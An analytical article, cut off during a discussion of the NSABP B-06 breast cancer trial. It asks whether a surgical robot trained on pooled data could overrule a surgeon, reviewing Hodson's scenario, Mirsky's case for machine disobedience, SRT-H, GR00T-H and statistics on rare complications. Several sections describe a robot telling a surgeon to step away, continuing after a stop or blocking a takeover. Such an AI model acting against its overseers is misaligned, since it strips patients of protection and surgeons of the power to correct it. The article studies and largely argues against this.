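# Could an autonomous surgical robot trained on shared data safely overrule a human surgeon?

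## What happens when a robot surgeon and a watching surgeon disagree?

An autonomous surgical robot decides on and performs some or all of an operation itself. Most robots in operating theatres today only reproduce the hand movements of the surgeon who steers them. But engineers are giving machines more of the work, and researchers now train robots on recordings of earlier operations instead of programming each movement. Records from many robots and hospitals can be pooled to train one system. A robot trained on pooled data might one day choose an action that no surgeon taught it. If a watching surgeon judges the action dangerous, either the robot or the surgeon has to give way.

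In *Machine Learning and Medical Education*, published on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog in October 2017, Hodson imagines such a disagreement. A robot makes an unorthodox move during an operation, and the observing surgeon reaches for the controls in alarm. The robot tells the surgeon to step away, claiming that, based on data from every operation that automated robots performed worldwide that year, "the approach I am taking is the best". Hodson does not say whether the surgeon obeys, whether the controls would have responded, or how the patient fared.

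### Hodson's argument

When human surgeons program a robot, it has only the skill they give it, so there is little reason to prefer its choices to theirs. Machine learning, in which a computer adjusts its own rules in response to feedback, removes that limit. Robots could also share data much faster than surgeons, who pass on what they know informally or through journals, and Hodson infers that robots might come to surpass human understanding of surgery. A surgeon who then overrode the robot by stopping it, correcting it or taking the instruments from it would be relying on personal knowledge and intuition over a far larger body of data, and would find the intervention hard to defend.

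Hodson also predicts that if robots get better results, they will take on most of the operating, and trainees will lose the practice that makes them competent. Patients may speed this up. Hodson suggests that some would rather have a machine learn from their bodies than a trainee, because it spares them exposure to another person and because they could ask for the robot's data to be deleted, which nobody can do with a trainee's memory. Surgeons who no longer operate would be unable to rescue an operation that goes wrong and poorly equipped to dispute the robot's plan. Hodson proposes training them in virtual reality.

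Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) had also written, seven months earlier in *Medical robotics*, that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline as specialists moved towards diagnosis and decision-making. Even robots that surgeons steer themselves seem to limit trainees' involvement. An article on the medical website KevinMD (2018) reported that very few residents, the surgeons in training, learned to use these robots effectively, although all finished their training entitled to use them.

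The two halves of the argument are in tension. If the robot is the better judge, it matters little that the observing surgeon can no longer object, but if the surgeon's objections are worth preserving through years of simulator training, an override cannot be so hard to defend. Both halves hold only if robots are good enough to displace surgeons from routine work but still occasionally fail in ways that a practised surgeon would catch. That is plausible, since a hospital would adopt robots for their usual results and keep the safeguard for exceptions.

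Hodson criticizes the assumption that a human surgeon will always be there as the safety net. His example, a survey chapter by two engineers, is not quite fair. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, wrote that surgeons still play a large role in patient safety because autonomy is in its infancy. Hodson inserted the word "will" into the quotation, which turned a remark about the present into a forecast. The safeguard Yip and Das describe is also mainly a check on plans before the robot carries them out. They point to ROBODOC, which mills bone under supervision, following a plan made by surgeons, and to CyberKnife, which computes a course of radiation for a human to review and edit. They do not discuss a surgeon who becomes alarmed partway through an operation.

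Hodson's complaint does accurately describe how the field works, though. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) examined the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance records for 2015 to 2023. With the more autonomous ones, the surgeon must review and decide what the robot should do, which keeps risk down. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for robots with still more autonomy.

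The weakest step in the argument is from the robot's large record to the conclusion that overriding it is indefensible. A reader of the same essay on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objected that the robot's announcement "is not a reason". The reader added that connected machines can spread incorrect information as readily as improvements, and that staff have caused accidents by trusting highly reliable instruments when these were faulty. Calling the announcement "not a reason" goes a little too far, because a good record is some evidence for the next decision, just as a surgeon's thousand previous operations are. But it is evidence about the robot in general. The observing surgeon needs to know why this move suits this patient, and the robot's message contains nothing about that.

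### How the robot came by its move

Whether a robot's unorthodox move is worth considering depends partly on how the robot learned to make it. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what it senses (camera images, the positions of its instruments, perhaps forces) into its next action.

In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests such policies on suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews. In outcome-based learning, engineers train the policy to choose actions that lead to better measured results, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries actions and receives a score. Engineers can combine the two. *SurgicAI* (2024), a platform for training surgical policies, collects experts' movements at remote controls,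 then applies both imitation and reinforcement learning.

A policy trained only to imitate surgeons is rewarded for resembling them, so it has no basis for rating a different action as better. If it makes an unorthodox move, the move is probably a mistake or a copy of an unusual demonstration. Outcome-based learning could in principle find a technique that surgeons have missed, but it could equally find one that scores well on the measured result and harms the patient in a way nobody measured. Hodson's robot must have learned from outcomes, or its message would have no basis. The research he cites had not gone that far. The researchers divided human examples of cutting and clearing away tissue into elementary motions, such as grasping and retraction, then tuned the sequence through repeated runs. Another system that Yip and Das describe learned to tie knots from 25 expert recordings, far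 fewer than a year of the world's operations would provide.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers grade surgical robots by how much of an operation the machine decides and performs. Yang and colleagues adapted the idea from self-driving cars and proposed six levels. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, later matched most of these levels to particular devices and tasks.

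| Level | Who decides and who acts | Surgical example | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | Da Vinci, whose instruments copy the surgeon's hands at a console | Attanasio and colleagues |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains | Mako, which constrains the cutting tool during joint replacement | Attanasio and colleagues |
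| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon specifies a task and the robot performs it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet inside an outline the surgeon has drawn | Attanasio and colleagues |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for a joint implant | Lee and colleagues |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises | A "robotic resident" that operates under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) | Yang and colleagues |
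| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot capable of everything a general surgeon does (hypothetical) | Yang and colleagues |

Writers apply the scale differently. Lee and colleagues place robotic bone milling at level 3 and found no cleared robot at level 4 or 5, whereas *Surgery 4.0* places the same kind of milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. They disagree about how to rate a machine that, as in both procedures, cuts tissue without a hand on the tool but follows a sequence fixed in advance. Attanasio and colleagues would call that automatic behaviour, which is predictable and fails if conditions change too much. They reserve "autonomous" for a system that makes large adaptations by planning its tasks. Definitions of level 4 also differ. Yang and colleagues put a supervising doctor in the room, while *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes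 complete procedures with minimal human intervention.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* reports that a technical guideline of the International Electrotechnical Commission divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In bone milling, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. Hodson's robot performs the first three functions and leaves only monitoring to the human. The disagreement is over whether monitoring includes the power to stop the robot.

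Hodson's scene therefore belongs at level 4. At level 5 no one needs to be watching, and at levels 0 to 2 the robot has no plan of its own that could conflict with the surgeon's. Level 3 is less clear-cut because, in Attanasio and colleagues' definition, the robot keeps revising its plan during the task, so a surgeon could approve one plan and then watch the robot carry out another. None of the levels determines who prevails in a dispute. A manufacturer could fit a level 4 robot with a stop button that always works, or with one that the robot's software can override.

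### Four things "overrule" could mean

The robot might raise an objection, ask for confirmation before it obeys, continue after the surgeon tells it to stop, or block the surgeon from taking control. People could describe any of these as overruling the surgeon, but they carry very different risks. Strictly, a robot overrules a surgeon only when it continues despite an override, so a robot that objects and then obeys does not count.

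In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues generally for machines that can refuse instructions, and grades refusal by the machine's autonomy. At lower levels, the system suggests a correction and the human decides whether to accept it. At higher levels, the system ignores a human input or, higher still, temporarily takes control from the human.

A robot that argues back takes up a few seconds of the surgeon's attention. The danger is that it may persuade a surgeon who is right to be alarmed not to act, and nobody can check a statement about a year of worldwide data while an instrument is moving. Hodson's robot only argues, as far as he describes it, but an order to step away, backed by figures the surgeon cannot inspect, could have much the same effect as locking the controls.

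When a robot asks the surgeon to confirm a command, the effect depends on what its instruments do while it waits. If they hold still, the surgeon already has most of the benefit of a stop. If they keep working, the robot is in effect refusing the command until the surgeon answers. To illustrate with assumed numbers, if a blade advances 5 millimetres a second and the question and answer take two seconds, the robot cuts another centimetre before it obeys.

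A robot that continues after being told to stop takes away the patient's simplest protection, and if the alarm was right, the injury continues. The best argument for allowing it is that stopping immediately could also cause harm if the robot is not in a safe state, meaning one in which it can halt without adding danger to the patient. A robot that has withdrawn its cutter from the tissue is in a safe state, but one that is halfway through closing a bleeding vessel is not. This argument supports letting the robot finish the closure before it halts, but not letting it finish the operation because its data support the plan.

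Blocking a takeover is worse still, because the surgeon can neither halt the error nor repair it, and any fault in the robot's sensing or policy continues uncorrected. But Hodson's own prediction gives a reason to be wary of takeovers. A surgeon who takes over must operate, perhaps at the most difficult moment and after years with little practice, while a surgeon who stops the robot only has to recognise danger. Loss of skill therefore weakens the case for a takeover sooner than the case for a stop.

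Mirsky's main example of justified disobedience is a guide dog that refuses a command to cross the road when a car is coming. The example is a good one, but it does not carry over to a robot that ignores a stop, because the dog disobeys by standing still while the robot would continue to cut. Mirsky also mentions dogs that pull their handlers away from an obstacle, which is closer to taking control, but the dog is then dealing with a single visible hazard and not a disputed treatment plan. Mirsky recommends that the machine infer the plan behind an instruction, check that plan against a standing objective such as the person's safety, and then propose an alternative, seek clarification or, if necessary, override. This is hard to apply to a stop button, because pressing it reveals very little about the surgeon's plan, and the surgeon may have noticed something that the robot's sensors do not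 detect.

### Being right and holding the power to stop

Hodson's scene conflates who is more often right with who should have the power to stop. Whether robots or surgeons choose better is a factual question that investigators could in principle settle by comparing results, if they agreed on what a good result is. For some steps, there is no agreement even on standard practice. Yip and Das note that expert surgeons have no consensus on the acceptable range of knee-to-hip angles in knee replacement.

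Who should have the power to stop an operation is a question of design and responsibility, which a better average record does not settle. A robot could make the better choice in the great majority of operations and still be wrong in most of those where a surgeon becomes alarmed, because surgeons object to only a small, unrepresentative share of its actions. Even a surgeon whose alarms are usually false might rightly keep the stop button if a needless pause delays the operation by a minute and a missed warning leads to a damaged artery. The balance changes again when there is no safe state in which to pause.

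Yang and colleagues asked whether people should trust fully autonomous medical robots if the robots prove superior to humans, and left the question open. Even a confident yes would not settle who should be able to stop an operation, because a hospital can let whichever operates better, robot or human, perform the surgery and still give someone else the means to interrupt it.

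## What can autonomous surgical robots do today, and how do they learn from shared data?

In hospitals, surgeons still steer most surgical robots themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, places most commercial systems at level 0. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, place surgical robots at level 1 because they depend almost entirely on a human steering them in real time. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both levels leave the decisions with the surgeon. Lee and colleagues did find level 3 robots in the FDA's records, such as the bone-milling machines. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan the surgeon approved before the operation still fits once cutting begins. Soft tissue is harder to plan for because it stretches, bleeds and moves. AquaBeam already removes some soft tissue, but robots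 that adapt to it as they cut or sew are still experimental.

Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that carried out two gallbladder removals on pigs, as Cockerill's *World First* (2026) explains, though news reports from July 2026 might suggest that the robots were autonomous. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) presented the operations as a first. Engineers and surgeons from the University of California San Diego published the results in *Nature* on 8 July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026). The robots' human shape may affect where they can work, but it is not evidence of autonomy.

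### From programmed sewing to learned surgery

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, is the best-known early attempt to automate surgery on soft tissue. Axel Krieger, an engineer now at Johns Hopkins University, became interested in building such a robot in 2011. In January 2022, STAR joined two ends of a pig's bowel, a procedure called an anastomosis, without human help, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Hopkins robot is first to perform laparoscopic surgery without assistance from humans* (2022). It worked laparoscopically, through small tubes inserted into the abdomen.

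*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR as relying on markers and on planning software that engineers had designed. According to the gastrointestinal review, early demonstrations of this kind matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency. But STAR was slower than a human, and ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* reported that it still needed a failsafe to detect errors and redo the work. If STAR placed a strange stitch, engineers could at least look for the cause in rules they had written.

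A learned policy has no such rule to inspect. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes a robot trained by imitation learning to do part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of a gallbladder. The robot has to find and grip the right duct and artery, close them with clips and cut them with scissors. *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, from Neuroscience News, describes this sequence as 17 tasks.

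The robot uses two policies. The high-level policy produces two instructions in words: a task instruction, which names the next objective, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag for whether the robot needs correcting. The low-level policy turns the corrective instruction into instrument movements if the flag is on, and the task instruction if it is off.

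The researchers collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the project page for *SRT-H*. Some showed the tasks going normally. In others, the person collecting the data deliberately created a problem, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover. Because the robot takes instructions in ordinary language, a person can also correct it by speaking. This overrides the robot's choice without stopping the robot or taking control of the instruments, but it helps only if the surgeon knows what the robot should do instead and has time to say it.

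Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight ex vivo gallbladders it had not trained on, and it completed the sequence on all of them without human intervention. This is strong evidence that a learned policy can carry out a long surgical step, but eight trials give only a rough idea of how often it fails. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. The tissue was also easier to operate on than a living patient. The robot handled red dye added to imitate blood, but *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs*, a summary of the work, notes that surgeons must also manage real bleeding, obstructed views and tissue that moves as the patient breathes.

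The researchers compared the robot with one surgeon. Both went through the motions of clipping and cutting with instruments altered to do neither, so that they could work on the same tissue. The robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that they could intervene if something happened, which accounts for some of the extra time. The comparison does not support Neuroscience News's description of the results as comparable to an expert surgeon's.

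Yee and colleagues tested imitation learning in live animals in 2026. A surgeon removed the appendixes of four rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors, and rehearsed each cut repeatedly before making it. This gave 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. A policy trained on these demonstrations then made one attempt on each of four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints halted the arm before the policy could act, and the operation was finished by hand. All four of these rabbits survived the week of observation.

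Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The policy moved the instruments, but much of the judgement about when to make each movement came from the surgeon, who positioned the instruments, pressed a key to indicate each phase of the operation, and could take back control at any moment. The team had built software to recognise the phase from video, but in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the policy's control steps. The robot could switch on its electric cutting current only if five conditions were met, including an interlock for the human operator.

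Robots have performed smaller tasks in other live-animal studies. Yee and colleagues describe a system by Long and colleagues (2025) that was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and then pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system that guided the camera through complete operations on living subjects and was associated with a lower workload than human assistance. According to the gastrointestinal review, camera work is a natural starting point for autonomy because it relieves routine burdens without displacing surgical judgement. Errors in aiming a camera are also easier to correct than errors in cutting.

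### The nearest thing to Hodson's shared data

Hodson's robot claimed to have learned from every operation that automated robots performed in a year. The closest real counterpart is Open-H-Embodiment, which Nelson and colleagues released in April 2026. It contains 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. Each recording is meant to pair video with kinematics, a record of how the instruments moved, although a few of the datasets lack reliable movement data. Until then, the largest public collection from a single surgical robot held about 20 hours, and for over a decade researchers had relied mainly on one that held three. Hospitals must satisfy ethics boards and privacy rules before sharing such recordings, and movement data is hard to extract from manufacturers' robots.

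Even so, 780 hours is very little surgery. Yee and colleagues cite about 3.15 million operations worldwide with da Vinci robots in 2025. If an operation takes two hours, which is an assumed figure, the whole collection is equivalent to 390 of them. Nor does all of it come from operations:

| Where the recordings were made | Hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on human patients | 499 | 64% |
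| Laboratory benches and artificial tissue | 119 | 15% |
| Digital simulation | 84 | 11% |
| Ex vivo tissue | 75 | 10% |
| Living subjects outside clinical operations | 3 | Under 1% |

Many institutions contributed to the collection, but 489 of its 499 hours of human surgery came from CMR Surgical, the British manufacturer of the Versius robot. Those hours cover the removal of prostates, gallbladders and wombs, and the repair of hernias. A policy trained on them will learn any habit shared by surgeons who use Versius as if it were standard practice.

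These are also recordings of human surgeons. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes the gallbladder portion as 99 operations in which the system logged the position of the surgeon's two hand controllers and the state of the clutch. The clutch lets a surgeon move a hand without moving the instrument, so some of the recorded hand movements don't correspond to any instrument movement. Nelson and colleagues list clutching among the peculiarities users must know about before training on such data. They asked each contributor to document these, along with details such as whether the operator was an expert surgeon or a machine-learning researcher.

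The labels in the collection mark phases of an operation, surgical gestures, instruments and anatomy, but not how the patient fared. Nelson and colleagues do not mention complications, readmissions or recovery among the data they release. A policy could learn from this collection how surgeons removed 99 gallbladders, but not which of the patients did well. Nelson and colleagues also say that a surgeon's next action depends partly on the patient's history, which a frame of video does not contain.

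More data may come from ordinary operations. In a national sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, cited by Yee and colleagues, surgeons performed about three in four minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody recorded. Sensors like those used on the rabbits could capture these movements. Because collecting data remains a central bottleneck, *SurgVIL* (2026) tries to estimate the movements from open surgical videos instead. But Yee and colleagues put the position error of such video methods at 6 to 12 millimetres. In their simulations, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres was enough to cut successful lifts of the appendix from 81% of runs to 19%.

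### How GR00T-H learns from the pool

Nelson and colleagues used the collection to train GR00T-H, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces instrument movements. They started from GR00T-N1.6, a general-purpose robot model from the chip company NVIDIA, and continued its training on 601 of the 780 hours, leaving out simulation, ultrasound and flexible endoscopy.

Robots differ in size and construction, so the same joint movement has different effects on different machines. Nelson and colleagues therefore recorded each action as a relative movement of the instrument tip, such as "move two millimetres left and turn slightly", which means the same thing on any robot.

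The policy still has to turn what it has learned into commands for a particular machine. GR00T-H has a separate output layer for each robot configuration, even when two configurations are the same robot model, because the cables inside surgical robots stretch and wear differently. One machine's experience can improve the rest of the network, which all configurations share, but each configuration needs its own recordings to train its output layer. This complicates Hodson's idea that robots can simply pass on what they know.

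Versius recordings make up roughly four-fifths of the 601 hours. To stop them from dominating, Nelson and colleagues limited them to 20% of training steps, and they supplied 19% of the final mixture. Another 35% came from one type of research robot at Johns Hopkins, with all recordings made on benches and animal tissue. About three-quarters of GR00T-H's training data came from laboratory work, although most of the pool's hours are operations on people. The cap is a sensible guard against learning one manufacturer's habits, but the size of a pool is a poor guide to what a policy has learned from it.

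The policy still wasn't ready to perform a specific task, so Nelson and colleagues trained it further on a small set of demonstrations from the robot and task they wanted to test. For suturing, they used about six hours of demonstrations.

### What pooling achieved

The main test was a complete suture on a silicone pad. The robot had to pick up the needle, hand it from one instrument to the other, drive it through the pad, pull it out and tie a knot. GR00T-H completed 5 of 20 attempts. The three other models tested completed none. They were GR00T-N1.6 without the surgical training, a smaller model called ACT that learned only from suturing demonstrations, and a video-based model called LingBot-VA, which the researchers tested in a separate session. All 20 of GR00T-H's attempts succeeded through the handover. Eight then failed while the robot was driving the needle through the pad, and seven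 more failed between pulling the needle out and finishing the knot.

Pooling also seemed to help the policy handle new conditions better. On a wound shape it had not been trained on, under different lighting, GR00T-H succeeded on 54% of subtasks on average, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT. This is a small example of distribution shift, and even GR00T-H's score fell, from about 73% under the original conditions.

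It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from sharing data between institutions. The training pool included recordings from the suturing benchmark, so GR00T-H had trained on more examples of the test task than its rivals had. Tests on MIRA, a surgical robot that was not in the training pool, give a better clue. After training on 22 minutes of MIRA data, GR00T-H was better than GR00T-N1.6 at picking up a needle. This suggests that training on other robots carried over to MIRA, though picking up a needle is a very different task from choosing a surgical technique.

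Nelson and colleagues then tried the policy on pork belly, dividing a suture into 29 steps and testing each one ten times. The success rate averaged 64% but varied widely between steps.

| Step | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up the needle | 10 |
| Three handovers | 9, 10 and 9 |
| Three knot-tying steps | 10, 10 and 10 |
| Opening the wound | 4 |
| Three thread-wrapping steps | 8, 4 and 8 |
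| Three attempts to grab the thread's tail | 5, 6 and 3 |
| Two thread-cutting steps | 2 and 3 |

The 64% is an average over separate trials, not the share of sutures the robot would complete. If the steps succeeded independently and the robot could not retry, it would complete at most 6% of sutures, because it would rarely get through both cutting steps (0.2 × 0.3). Steps do not fail quite so independently, and a robot that can recover from mistakes, as SRT-H can, will do better. But a robot can still do well on single steps and poorly on a whole procedure, because the chances of failure accumulate. To finish 17 steps in a row nine times out of ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.4% on each.

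Nelson and colleagues do not know how the policy would perform on live tissue, and they think it must be tested in animals before anyone considers it for humans. Their recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples of things going wrong. GR00T-H also cannot detect or respond to unexpected events such as torn tissue, a failed instrument or movement by the patient. If tissue tore during an operation, an observing surgeon's alarm would therefore contain information that the robot lacked.

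### Why an imitator's unorthodox move is probably an error

SRT-H and GR00T-H both learn by imitation. In its simplest form, imitation learning adjusts the robot's policy to maximise the average of log π(*a* | *s*) over recorded pairs of situation and action, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* when the robot senses *s*. This makes the surgeons' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include the patient's result, so training cannot teach the policy that a departure from surgeons' practice is better.

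SRT-H's mistakes fit this account. At one point, its clip applier aimed at both tubes when it should have closed only one. At other times it overshot its target, or the grasping tool missed the gallbladder. A surgeon watching might well have taken any of these movements for an unorthodox technique, but each was an error, which the high-level policy then corrected. In tests of its predictions, that policy identified the next task correctly 97% of the time but chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

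Closer imitation does not necessarily make a policy safer, because the average error over all movements can fall while the few movements that matter most get worse. In simulation, Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy, retraining more and more layers of the part that interprets images. As they retrained more layers, the average error in imitating surgeons fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

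An imitator's odd move is usually a mistake, but there are exceptions. A policy trained on data from many hospitals might reproduce a technique that is standard in one and unfamiliar in another, and an observing surgeon would be wrong to think it dangerous merely because it was strange. A policy trained on many surgeons might also execute an accepted technique more steadily than any one of them, as SRT-H's smoother movements hint. Engineers could also train only on operations that ended well, which would give the policy some information about results. But the policy would still be copying what surgeons did, so none of this supports a claim that a move outside accepted practice is the best one available.

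### What the robot would need to know

Outcome-based learning could support such a claim in principle, because it adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of a measured result. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected result if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. An unorthodox move *u* is better than the customary move *c* when *Q*(*s*, *u*) − *Q*(*s*, *c*) is positive. Hodson's robot implicitly claimed that this difference was positive when it told the surgeon to step away. To estimate the difference from records of real operations, engineers would need a kind of data that Open-H-Embodiment does not provide.

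To train a robot on patient outcomes, researchers would need to connect its movement data to patients' later medical records, because a problem such as a leaking bowel join may appear days after the recording ends. They can avoid this by rewarding a result that the robot can measure immediately. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that in *SurgicAI*, for instance, policies that divide suturing into stages complete the whole task more than half the time. But a reward for completing a suture cannot show whether patients would have recovered better with a different one.

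The records would also need variation in technique. If every surgeon places a clip in the same spot, the data contain no information about what happens when the clip goes elsewhere, however many operations they cover. Where surgeons do differ, they may reserve an unusual technique for difficult cases, so confounding can make a technique look better or worse than it is.

Simulation offers a way around this because a policy can try any move there without harming anyone, but the simulator has to predict correctly how tissue responds. Nelson and colleagues trained a simulator on their pooled recordings. Given a picture of the operating field and a series of instrument movements, it generates video of what would happen next. Its predictions were less accurate for tissue than for laboratory benches, and the measures used cannot show whether the contact between instrument and tissue is physically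 plausible. The simulator also learned mostly from successful demonstrations. It has the fewest recordings of unorthodox moves, so its predictions about them should be trusted least.

Finally, engineers would need a way to tell which of a robot's thousands of actions led to a result. The policy that Yee and colleagues tested on rabbits ran at five steps a second. At that rate, an assumed 40-minute operation would take 12,000 steps but give only one result for the patient. That result alone would not show which step caused a complication, or whether some steps were unwise even though the patient did well.

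Grouping movements into recognisable steps makes the problem smaller because engineers can then compare operations in which surgeons performed one step differently. But the computer must recognise the steps correctly. Nelson and colleagues labelled some operations by hand and used software to label the rest. On gallbladder removals, the software correctly identified the phase about 65% of the time and the surgeon's gesture 56% of the time.

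Such errors make real differences between techniques look smaller. In a hypothetical example, one technique causes complications in 2% of patients and another in 6%. Surgeons use them equally often, and software mistakes each for the other in a fifth of cases. The recorded rates would then be 2.8% and 5.2%, reducing the apparent gap from 4 percentage points to 2.4. The robot would need data from far more operations to detect this smaller gap, and it might miss the better technique.

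## When could pooled data be a better guide than a surgeon's judgement?

Open-H-Embodiment lacks records that connect a robot's movements to how each patient fared, but engineers may one day have them. The best reason to trust a robot trained on such records is that some complications are too rare for one surgeon to learn from. A surgeon soon notices that a technique is slow or awkward. But if a complication affects three patients in a thousand, a surgeon could spend an entire career using a technique that doubles the risk and never find out.

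Bile duct injury during gallbladder removal is one such complication. The duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine, and surgeons can mistake it for the smaller duct they are supposed to cut. Blohm, Sandblom and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy*, analysed 154,934 gallbladder removals from Sweden's national registry. Surgeons injured a bile duct in 0.3% of planned operations and 0.4% of urgent ones. Estimates vary with the definition of injury. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and all injuries at 0.4%. A rate of 0.3% is therefore realistic for planned surgery.

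### How many operations it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose that a robot's unorthodox way of exposing the duct halves the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.15%. The halving is an assumption. To detect it, researchers would compare one group of operations done in the customary way with another done in the new way. A standard formula gives the number of operations they need in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

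*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complication rates. Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 15,600 operations in each group, with about 47 injuries expected in one and 23 in the other.

A surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year would need about 78 years to fill one group. Even that pace is unusual. On average, the surgeons in the Swedish registry had done 24 removals in the preceding year, and the busiest had done 210. A fleet of robots that performs 100,000 a year could fill both groups in under four months. The advantage depends heavily on the size of the effect, as these assumed cases show:

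| Fall in the complication rate | Operations per group | Time for one surgeon to fill both groups (200 a year) | Time for a fleet to fill both groups (100,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 0.3% to 0.15% | 15,600 | 156 years | Under 4 months |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 470 years | 11 months |
| 0.3% to 0.27% | 495,000 | 4,950 years | 10 years |

An attentive surgeon could discover the first of these differences alone. Discovering the middle two would require data from a fleet or a very large registry. Even a fleet could not collect enough data in a year to detect the last. A robot that cites a year's data, as Hodson's does, therefore could not honestly claim that its approach is "the best" if the rival technique is only slightly worse.

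A long career without a bile duct injury is also weaker evidence of a safe technique than it seems. A surgeon who does 24 removals a year for 30 years does 720 in all. At the rates assumed above, that surgeon would expect to cause about two injuries with the customary technique and one with the new technique. About one in nine surgeons using the customary technique would still cause none, by luck alone.

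A fair comparison with the fleet would also count what surgeons learn beyond their own cases. Teachers, textbooks and journals pass on the pooled experience of the profession. The Swedish registry adds 12,000 to 14,000 gallbladder removals a year, enough to fill both groups in two to three years. The fleet's advantage over surgery as a whole is therefore much smaller than its advantage over one surgeon.

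Pooled records have revealed a difference that no individual surgeon could have detected. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compares operations in which surgeons steered a robot with ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons injured a bile duct in 0.72% of the robot-assisted operations and 0.23% of the others. To detect even a threefold difference, the formula requires about 3,100 operations in each group, and a surgeon doing 200 operations a year would need 31 years to complete both groups. The finding does not concern autonomous robots, but it shows that a new technique can be considerably worse without the surgeons who use it being able to notice.

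The formula assumes that patients are assigned to techniques at random. Surgeons chose which patients had robot-assisted surgery, so confounding could explain some of the gap, although the gap was about threefold among low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike. A larger sample would make the estimate look more precise without removing any confounding that made it misleading.

A fleet would be well suited to a randomised trial. Its software could randomly assign each consenting patient to one of two techniques and then perform that technique consistently. But Hodson's robot cites "every single operation" that robots performed in a year, which sounds like routine records. If the robots chose their techniques based on what they saw in each patient, those records could not support its claim as well as 31,200 randomised operations could.

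### A trial that overturned surgeons' convictions

Data have shown before that most surgeons were wrong about an operation they performed routinely. Until 1970, more than 90% of breast cancer patients had a radical mastectomy, according to *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*. The operation, developed by the American surgeon William Halsted, removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. It was based on the theory that cancer spreads outwards in an orderly way, so removing more tissue should remove more of the disease.

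*Development of the Breast Surgical Oncology Fellowship in the United States* (Westcott, Jones and Fleshman, 2022) describes how Bernard Fisher of the University of Pittsburgh came to doubt this. His laboratory studies suggested that the spread of a tumour depends on the relationship between the tumour and the patient's body, not on anatomy. In a trial he began in 1971, women without affected lymph nodes survived just as long when surgeons left the chest muscles in place. In 1976 his research group, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), began a second trial, B-06, to find out whether surgeons needed to remove the breast at all.

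The trial enrolled 2,163 women with early breast cancers no more than 4 centimetres across. According to Wiki Journal Club's *NSABP B-06*, it randomly assigned 713 of them to mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, 719 to lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a margin around it, and 731 to lumpectomy followed by radiation. Surgeons removed lymph nodes from the armpit in all three groups. If the tissue removed in a lumpectomy had cancer at its edge, the woman then had a mastectomy but stayed in the study.

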